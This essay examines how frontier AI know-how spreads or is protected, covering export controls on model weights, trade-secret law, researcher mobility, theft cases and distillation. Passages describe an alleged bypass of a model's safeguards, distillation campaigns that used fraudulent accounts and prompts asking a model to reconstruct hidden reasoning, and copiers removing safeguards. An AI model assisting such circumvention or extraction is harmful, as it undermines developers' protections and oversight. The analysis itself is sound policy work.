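In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration used export law to control model weights for the first time. Its AI Diffusion Rule exempted open-weight models and covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than almost any existing model had used. The Trump administration announced the end of the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, and said that it had "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a rescission, while Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* refers only to a policy of not enforcing the rule. No general control on weights appears to have replaced it.

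Thirteen months later the same administration used export law much more aggressively. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most powerful models, without a licence. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably separate its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

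This was the first known use of American export powers against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Officials were apparently worried that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards and could use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen showed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

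On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The department lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Legion, a legal technology company, had sued because it used Fable and had employees in Canada. It then dropped its claims (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so the lawsuit never settled whether the order was legal.

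There are good reasons to doubt that it was. Harvard Law Review points out that a customer who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The department itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as a release. According to Mondaq, it also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law didn't already cover it. The government could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But export rules don't treat giving a foreign colleague a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct its source code.

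These objections protect customers but not researchers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the weights "the cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. An order restricted to weights, or to the code and documents that describe a training method, would therefore be easier to defend. The department could issue it confidentially and without public consultation. So the state can already cut off part of a private company's staff from the company's secrets, and in June it did so in one evening.

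Such an order would still be a clumsy way to keep know-how secret. It would not make foreign researchers forget what they had already learned, or stop an American engineer from taking a method to another American company, whose security might be worse. Rozenshtein warns that controls on weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government. In the longer term, he thinks the controls would make it very difficult for American developers to recruit foreign talent. Some of those people might go to work for foreign competitors and take their know-how with them.

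### The free-speech objection

EFF argues that export controls on AI models raise the same constitutional problem as the old controls on encryption, because software conveys ideas and technical know-how, and requiring permission to share it restricts speech. EFF considers such rules especially suspect when officials impose them on one company without clear standards. But it accepts that the real cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited regulation.

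The precedent supports protecting some kinds of AI knowledge more than others. The appeal judges in the Bernstein case stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and they did not decide whether the same protection applied to programs that only a computer can read. People don't read a model's weights to learn what its developers think, so a court might give weights less protection. A lecture or paper about a training method is ordinary speech, so the compact ideas that leak most easily are also the hardest for the government to suppress by law.

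But the objection matters only if somebody wants to speak. Frontier developers already hide most of their methods and would have little reason to sue over an order to keep hiding them. University researchers and developers of open-weight models would be more likely to challenge it. Employees who have signed confidentiality agreements are also in a weaker position than Morland was. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, because he had broken a promise to submit his writing for review. A state could avoid much of the legal difficulty of silencing researchers by getting them to sign similar agreements first.

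### What Washington has chosen so far

By early December 2026 the US government had apparently made no public move to classify frontier AI research. The administration has concentrated instead on finished models. In June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that a group led by the NSA was to design the review. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) explains that the review applies to models with advanced cyber capabilities, which officials measure with a classified benchmark.

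Officials completed the White House framework for testing AI models by the beginning of August but have kept it confidential. Companies don't have to disclose the results or whether they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as de facto licensing. The government is therefore keeping its tests secret, while developers decide how to protect their methods.

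Bills in Congress also deal more with dangerous models than with leaked methods. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing such a model. The bills' prospects are unclear. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI laws but considers the scope and timing uncertain while a Republican is president.

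Some of this oversight could make secrets harder to keep. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors who only test a finished model may learn little about how the company trained it. If they also examine training code or internal research, they could leak what they learn.

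## How knowledge leaves AI companies

No special secrecy law covers AI developers' methods, so they rely mainly on ordinary trade secret law, which also protects recipes and customer lists. This law lets a company sue an employee who leaves with its files. But in California, where most American frontier developers have their headquarters, it does little to stop that employee from joining a competitor.

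### What a company can forbid

According to *A Practical Guide to Protecting AI Models with Trade Secrets* (Ghiam and Pauling, 2025), US federal law sets two conditions for a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because competitors don't generally know it and couldn't readily find it out. An algorithm or a way of preparing data can qualify. The owner doesn't have to register the secret but may lose protection by being careless with it. Ghiam and Pauling therefore advise giving access only to people who need the information for their jobs, which would also reduce the number of people who know it.

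Since 2016, owners of trade secrets have been able to sue in federal court for damages and for an order against using or disclosing the secret. Theft can also be a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. But a rival that independently discovers the same method may legally use it.

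Employers also use confidentiality agreements, which can forbid staff to reveal the company's code, methods or plans even after they leave. But federal law protects employees who confidentially report a suspected crime to the government, even if the report contains trade secrets. California's courts may also refuse to enforce an agreement so broad that it keeps people out of their profession. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), an appeal court rejected confidentiality terms that would in effect have barred a former employee of a quantitative trading firm from working in that field.

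### Why staff can join a rival

A non-compete clause is a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving a job. California has refused to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees since 1872, and since 2024 its law has explicitly extended this to clauses signed in other states. An OpenAI researcher in San Francisco can therefore leave and join Anthropic immediately.

Some other states are stricter. In 1995 a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of his new job at Quaker for several months. The judges accepted that he could hardly do the job without drawing on PepsiCo's plans, even if he meant to keep them secret. A California court rejected this reasoning in 2002. The federal statute also prevents judges from restricting someone's new job merely because of what they know.

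British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it is no wider than the employer reasonably needs. Many contracts also require months of notice, and the employer can make the employee spend that time at home on full pay, known as garden leave. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind used non-competes of six months for some British staff and a year for some senior researchers.

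These rules could produce a useful delay. Suppose a rival would need eleven months to discover a method itself. Hiring a researcher who knows the method won't save it any time if it has to wait a year for that person to start. If it has to wait six months, it gains five months. In California, where it doesn't have to wait, it can gain all eleven.

California's ban on noncompete agreements also weakens Aschenbrenner's comparison of AI companies to quantitative trading firms. Many of those firms are in New York or Chicago, and they commonly pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for about a year. Such noncompetes may explain much of their success in keeping secrets.

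### Files and skill

Employees may take their general skill to a new job but not their employer's secrets. An engineer's ability to diagnose a failing training run, for example, is mostly skill, much of it tacit knowledge, and the next employer is entitled to it. The exact settings that made the last model train well could be a trade secret, and copying the file that contains them could be theft.

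In principle the settings are still a trade secret if the engineer memorises them, but the former employer would struggle to prove that the engineer had used them. Copying a file often leaves a record on the company's system, but if the engineer suggests a better setting at a meeting in the new job, the former employer may never hear of it. If it does, the engineer can say the idea came from experience or a published paper.

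Judges can sometimes restrict what a new employee works on once there is evidence of copying. When Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, sued Uber over files that an engineer had taken, the court barred him from overseeing Uber's work on lidar, a laser-based sensor. CCN's *Elon Musk* notes that the order applied even though the engineer said the files had been deleted. Waymo would have had a much weaker case for such an order if he had not taken the files.

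### How often people move

The venture-capital firm SignalFire found in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. These figures cover people hired several years ago, when the companies were much smaller, and include many who had no important secrets.

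OpenAI's loss of 33% over two years is about 18% a year, slightly less than Hanford's construction crews lost every month. But departures matter more at an AI company. If a team of 50 shared a secret, about 16 people who still knew it would leave within two years at OpenAI's rate.

Researchers also move in groups, which can bring practical skill that no single recruit has. In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced eleven recruits to Meta's new superintelligence laboratory, seven of them from OpenAI. Within about two months, two other recruits had left the laboratory for OpenAI, where both had worked before. In January 2026 two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up launched by former OpenAI staff, returned to OpenAI with a colleague.

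### Does knowledge move with them?

The best evidence comes from older industries. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999), Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut used patents to follow semiconductor engineers between employers. Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, so citations roughly record who learned from whom. Almeida and Kogut found that engineers who changed jobs within a region helped spread knowledge among its companies.

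Some employers learn more from recruits than others. Song, Almeida and Wu's *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003) studied engineers who left American companies for foreign ones. The new employers learned more when they were less committed to their existing technology and when the recruits' expertise differed more from the employers' own. If AI follows the same pattern, a developer that is behind has more to gain from a recruit than one that already works much like the recruit's last employer.

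Non-compete law affects how often people change jobs. Michigan began to allow non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when its legislature repealed an old antitrust statute. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009) that job changes among the state's inventors then fell by about 8% relative to states that still banned non-competes. Because the drop was modest, preventing job-hopping on California's scale would probably take more than a change in contract law.

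None of these studies measures the spread of secrets directly, because they all rely on patents, which are public.

### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-known criminal case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*, prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages about Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The pages describe how to build the computing system that trains a model, rather than how to design the model.

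While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the company claimed experience with Google's platform in one document and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding also had someone else use his badge at Google's office while he was in China.

According to the 2024 indictment, Google found the uploads at the end of December 2023, 19 months after the first one. It found them only after learning that Ding had publicly presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive.

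In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding on the remaining counts to one day less than a year in prison.

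According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard sentencing range was only zero to six months. Chhabria thought that too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs got 14 years. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, and his lawyers said that he may have to leave the United States and that Zhisuan is defunct. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

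### xAI's lawsuits

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok chatbot and accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li had copied secrets from his work laptop to personal storage, and said it had discovered the copying by reviewing its security logs. CCN reports that Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from any role at OpenAI related to generative AI until xAI confirmed that its secrets had been deleted.

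xAI then sued OpenAI itself, claiming that eight former employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they moved there. Lin dismissed the claim in February 2026, but let xAI try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. She dismissed the revised version on 15 June because xAI had still not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything (The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026)). This time she did so with prejudice, as Chen (2026), in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, reports, which means that xAI can't file the claim again.

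The ruling, which did not clear the employees, means that a company can't win against a rival just by showing that its former staff took files and now work there. It also has to connect the rival to the theft or to some use of the secrets, and the rival is likely to hold most of that evidence.

### Apple and OpenAI

Apple has had more success getting that kind of evidence, although its dispute with OpenAI concerns consumer devices rather than AI models. OpenAI says 400 Apple employees have joined it. On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary and two former Apple employees, alleging that recruits had brought files on unreleased products and that OpenAI had asked candidates to bring "actual parts" to job interviews.

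In October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple interview guides and other hiring records, but not early access to OpenAI's hardware research, according to Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026). The two sides' forensic experts disagree about what one former Apple engineer did with a confidential file.

At a hearing on 14 October, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an order against OpenAI. The company then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues and to preserve copies of 14 employees' devices (The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*). Apple's lawyer told Davila, "They don't have 400 bad apples, your Honour, they have a few bad apples". If so, the great majority of these moves involved no theft that Apple could identify, though the recruits still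 brought what they had learned at Apple.

OpenAI denies wrongdoing and has accused Apple of the same thing. It alleges that an employee who returned to Apple after six months sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts and described an unreleased OpenAI product to Apple's executives. On 27 November it filed counterclaims, which also challenge Apple's confidentiality agreements and a rule that stops former employees from recruiting old colleagues for a year. Apple denies obtaining OpenAI's confidential information through the employee.

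Three days later Apple asked to expand its own lawsuit, which now lists at least 481 trade secrets. Apple claims that OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Tan, moved tens of thousands of confidential files to a personal computer, Mekelburg reports in *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*. Neither company has proved its allegations, and the trial is due to start on 19 July 2027, according to *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026).

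### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in a conference room that executives used to discuss research and business plans. Investigators think it had been there for about two days. In October prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer on OpenAI's product team. They allege that surveillance cameras recorded him near the room, which he had no permission to enter, and that security staff later found a similar device in his bag (National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*).

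Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with illegal interception of conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and not with stealing trade secrets or spying. The authorities have not publicly established that any foreign government was involved. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and the trial is due in January, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

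On 24 November a judge approved Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was over (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026)). Whether or not the trial finds Alfozan responsible, somebody apparently thought conversations in the OpenAI conference room were worth recording.

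### Secrets published by mistake

A company can also reveal its secrets by accident. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its programming assistant, and mistakenly included a file from which anyone could recover the program's source code, about half a million lines. Anthropic said that human error in packaging the release was the cause, and that it had exposed no customer data or credentials. Days earlier, another mistake had made a draft announcement of its Mythos model public.

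People copied the code widely before Anthropic could get it taken down. The code showed competitors how the company makes a model work as a programming assistant, and revealed some unreleased features. But it did not contain the model's weights or training methods, so the most valuable know-how stayed inside the company. Anthropic still has copyright in the code, but that doesn't stop competitors from learning the ideas in it.

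### What court records miss

Companies and individuals filed about 1,500 trade-secret cases in US federal courts in 2025, 20% more than the year before and the most in at least a decade, according to Lex Machina data reported by Mint. The figures cover every industry, so they don't measure how much AI know-how leaked. The rise could mean that theft is more common, or that companies are better at detecting it or quicker to sue. OpenAI argues that Apple's lawsuit is meant to discourage Apple employees from leaving.

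The cases also over-represent the kinds of leak that leave evidence. Ding, Li and the former Apple employees all face or faced claims about files, and the recorder was an object somebody could find. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, advise AI companies to watch important employees more closely when they are interviewing elsewhere or selling their shares. This monitoring may catch people who copy files before they leave, but it won't catch anyone who just remembers a method.

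Nobody knows how many leaks go undetected. After the arrest at OpenAI, the security consultant Randy Watt said that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", according to Mint. He offered no evidence for the number, and his firm sells security assessments. Ding's case is better evidence that companies miss many leaks. He copied files for about a year without Google noticing, and Google might never have caught him if he had been slightly more discreet.

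Talk between friends at different companies is even harder to observe. Eric von Hippel's *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1987) found that engineers at American steelmakers often took technical problems to someone they knew at a competitor, who helped expecting a favour in return. Most of the managers knew about this and tolerated it. But the engineers tended to hold back know-how that gave their own company a major advantage.

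AI researchers in San Francisco may behave similarly, since many of them have worked together before. If they do, everyday tricks will spread quickly among the American developers, while the most valuable methods will spread more slowly. That would not immediately give the methods to a Chinese developer, whose staff mostly live elsewhere. But it would increase the number of companies that a spy could steal them from, and the developer that discovered a method has no control over security at the others.

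## Discovery without a leak

A developer that never lost a file or an employee could still lose its lead, because rivals can learn a great deal without a leak (premise 4). A rival may see that something is possible and try to work out how to do it, find the same method independently, read about it in someone else's paper, or study a product the developer sells.

### Public-key cryptography, found twice

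Cryptographers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key encryption before Diffie and Hellman did. In January 1970 James Ellis wrote an internal report arguing that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key, but he had no practical method. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had joined GCHQ about two months earlier, heard about the idea from a colleague. By most accounts he worked out the system later known as RSA in an evening. By 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, had found a way for two people to agree on a key in public.

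Williamson's method shows how little there was to hide. Two people openly agree on a prime number, say 23, and a second number, say 5. The first person secretly picks 4, calculates 5⁴ = 625, and sends the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 4. The second secretly picks 3, calculates 5³ = 125, and sends the remainder, which is 10. The first then raises 10 to the power of 4, and the second raises 4 to the power of 3. Both divide by 23 and get a remainder of 18, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 4 and 10. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a fast way to work out the key from them on an ordinary computer.

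GCHQ said nothing in public until December 1997, and there is no sign that anyone leaked the methods, but academics found them anyway. Ralph Merkle, a Berkeley student, thought of a cruder scheme in 1974. Diffie and Hellman published theirs in November 1976, and the three MIT researchers found RSA in the spring of 1977. GCHQ's secrecy therefore gave it a lead of about three and a half years on RSA and nearly seven years on Ellis's basic idea.

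Knowing what to look for helped. Cocks had Ellis's argument that a solution existed, and the MIT researchers had read Diffie and Hellman's description of what such a system would have to do. But a hint doesn't guarantee a quick result. GCHQ's mathematicians had known of Ellis's idea for more than three years before Cocks found a way to make it work.

Secrecy worked much better in another case from cryptography. In 1974 researchers at IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking a cipher by comparing how it encrypts pairs of slightly different messages. They designed the American government's standard cipher to resist it and kept the technique secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the same technique in 1990. A private company had kept a compact idea secret for about 16 years, even though the cipher's design was public.

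It is therefore hard to say how long rediscovery usually takes. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, but such a list leaves out whatever only one group found. AI methods probably don't stay secret as long as IBM's did, because few people outside government studied ciphers in the 1970s, whereas thousands of researchers now work on language models and face similar problems.

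One AI example is the Chinchilla result about the best size for a model. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew it before DeepMind published it. Because researchers change companies and gossip, outsiders can't tell whether those companies discovered it independently.

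### What o1 gave away

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model's successful attempts. The model's results kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI also published several complete examples of the model's reasoning, but did not disclose the algorithm or the training problems. The product showed users only a summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason.

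Like the bombing of Hiroshima, the release showed rivals that an expensive line of research would work. It also showed them roughly where to look. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later and released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025. The R1 paper credits o1 as the first model to get better results by lengthening its reasoning.

The paper's most striking experiment was a version called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took its V3 model and gave it problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a program could check. It supplied no human examples of reasoning. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, say 16, and each answer received a reward r, for instance 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The program then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

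A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. During training, R1-Zero's success rate on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

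DeepSeek had published this scoring method in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it may mainly have learned from OpenAI's release a better use for a tool it already had. The Chinese developer Moonshot released a reasoning model on the same day as R1, with a paper describing a broadly similar approach. With o1 as an example, more than one team could evidently work out a version of the method.

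Shlegeris estimates that OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months before releasing it. If so, the Chinese models came about 14 months after OpenAI had an early version but only four months after the public saw one. That fits the idea that rivals learned much of what they needed from the product itself. But DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which it finished only in December 2024, so it might not have managed R1 much earlier even if it had seen o1 sooner.

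R1 may also not have matched o1 as closely as the headlines suggested. DeepSeek reported nearly equal scores on the mathematics contest, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, an analysis of results on the WeirdML machine-learning benchmark, finds that R1 did not catch up, though it describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model.

### Did DeepSeek copy o1?

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation, training a model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In written testimony to a U.S. House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1, and noted that DeepSeek's paper described using external data. But using external data doesn't show that the data came from OpenAI.

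DeepSeek answered the charge when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025. The company told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text generated by other companies' models.

Both accounts could be partly true. Researchers at Berkeley reproduced the R1-Zero effect on a simple number game within days, for about $30 of computing, so the method works without anyone's secret reasoning data. That supports DeepSeek's account of how R1 learned to reason. The reproduction doesn't show what was in V3's training data, which DeepSeek has not published.

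### One publisher is enough

DeepSeek released R1's weights publicly, described the training stage by stage, and reported two approaches it had tried and abandoned, which saved other researchers from repeating them. After that, OpenAI's silence about the general method protected very little, even from developers that could not have worked it out themselves.

Aschenbrenner discounted premise 4 partly because the leading American companies had stopped publishing. R1 shows the weakness in that argument. A secret that several developers have found independently lasts only until one of them publishes it, and that developer may be in another country. A developer that is behind can also have a good commercial reason to publish, because giving its work away can attract users and recruits.

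However, developers rarely publish everything. DeepSeek withheld its training data and most of its training code. Shlegeris says open-weight developers still hide details such as their data mixture, although he doubts this matters much for his purposes. As with the laser papers, a rival that reads everything published may still have months of experiments to do. American developers can also gain time by publishing late. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

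### Learning from a product on sale

When a company sells access to a model, customers can use the model's answers to train another model, a technique called distillation. In the simplest form, the copier sends the stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek did this openly with R1, training smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples to make them competent reasoners. Many developers distil their own large models to make cheaper ones.

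The copier doesn't need to know how the developer trained the original. Hiding o1's training method was therefore no defence against distillation, though hiding its raw reasoning was. The copier gets a set of abilities but not the method for improving on them, so it may have to distil again each time a better model goes on sale.

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House select committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. OpenAI had detected new, disguised methods of getting around its defences, according to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026). FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) adds that OpenAI said the copying had continued over the past year.

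Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made the more detailed accusation that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |
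| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, tools, operating a computer |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |

Anthropic says DeepSeek collected Claude's answers and also had Claude grade responses, using the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's prompts also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would partly get around a developer's decision to hide the original reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

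DeepSeek is the most famous of the three but accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges. Its 150,000 exchanges are also less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to train its own small models. They could have helped with particular skills but are unlikely to explain most of what DeepSeek's models can do. The same argument does not apply to MiniMax, which had 13 million exchanges.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other records, some of which matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. Outsiders can't check this, because the post gives totals and one approximate prompt but not the records. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. It supports export controls on chips, and it argues that people who see Chinese progress as evidence against the controls don't know about the copying. The post contains no reply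 from the accused companies, and DeepSeek's denial about R1 predates these accusations.

Some of this may not be wrongful. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. American trade-secret law lets a company take apart a product it has bought to see how it works. But the same law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, so the fake accounts could matter more in court than the distillation.

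The US government has sided with the American developers. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused actors in China and elsewhere of industrial-scale distillation. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he warned that the copiers could sell products that seem to perform about as well as the originals on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and could deliberately strip out the safeguards.

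### How far behind the followers are

If rivals can learn in all these ways, the practical question is how long it takes them. Nobody has measured this for individual secrets, but researchers have measured how far the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, lag behind the best closed ones.

The main estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and from two government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* in July 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April.

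| Source | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined score on many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro |

For each day in the first five months of 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the resamples. This is a generous test, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher.

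AISI matched each open model with the older closed model that performed most like it. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as models from February. The longer test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as a model from November 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model from seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier. AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In its unpublished tests of models from the first nine months of 2025, open models lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

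CAISI used a statistical method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, a model from eight months earlier.

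The benchmarks DeepSeek chose put the same model only about two months behind. In CAISI's tests, it scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, against 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but 44% against 60% on a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private. A developer can tune its model for a public test, deliberately or not, but not for one it has never seen. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four-month figure would give eight months, the same as CAISI's.

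Later results also support the longer figures, at least for hacking. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Moonshot's newest model significantly below the most recent frontier models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an October analysis put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on cyber benchmarks.

### Why the lag doesn't measure secrecy

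These figures mix several causes, so they don't show that secrecy gives an American developer a lead of 4 to 8 months. Chip limits hold Chinese developers back even when they know the methods. Distillation narrows the gap by letting a model score well even though its developer's methods are behind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. One possible reason is that American developers block many hacking requests, which leaves less to copy.

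A rough calculation shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train V4 Pro and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though it calls the second figure speculative. If CAISI is right that the two models are about equally capable, DeepSeek matched GPT-5 some eight months later with about a seventh of the computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that better methods historically halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, which would suggest DeepSeek needed about half. Either its methods were very good, or distillation made up the difference, or the estimates are off. Very good methods would mean that American secrecy was not holding DeepSeek back much, but if DeepSeek relied on distillation, it may have been.

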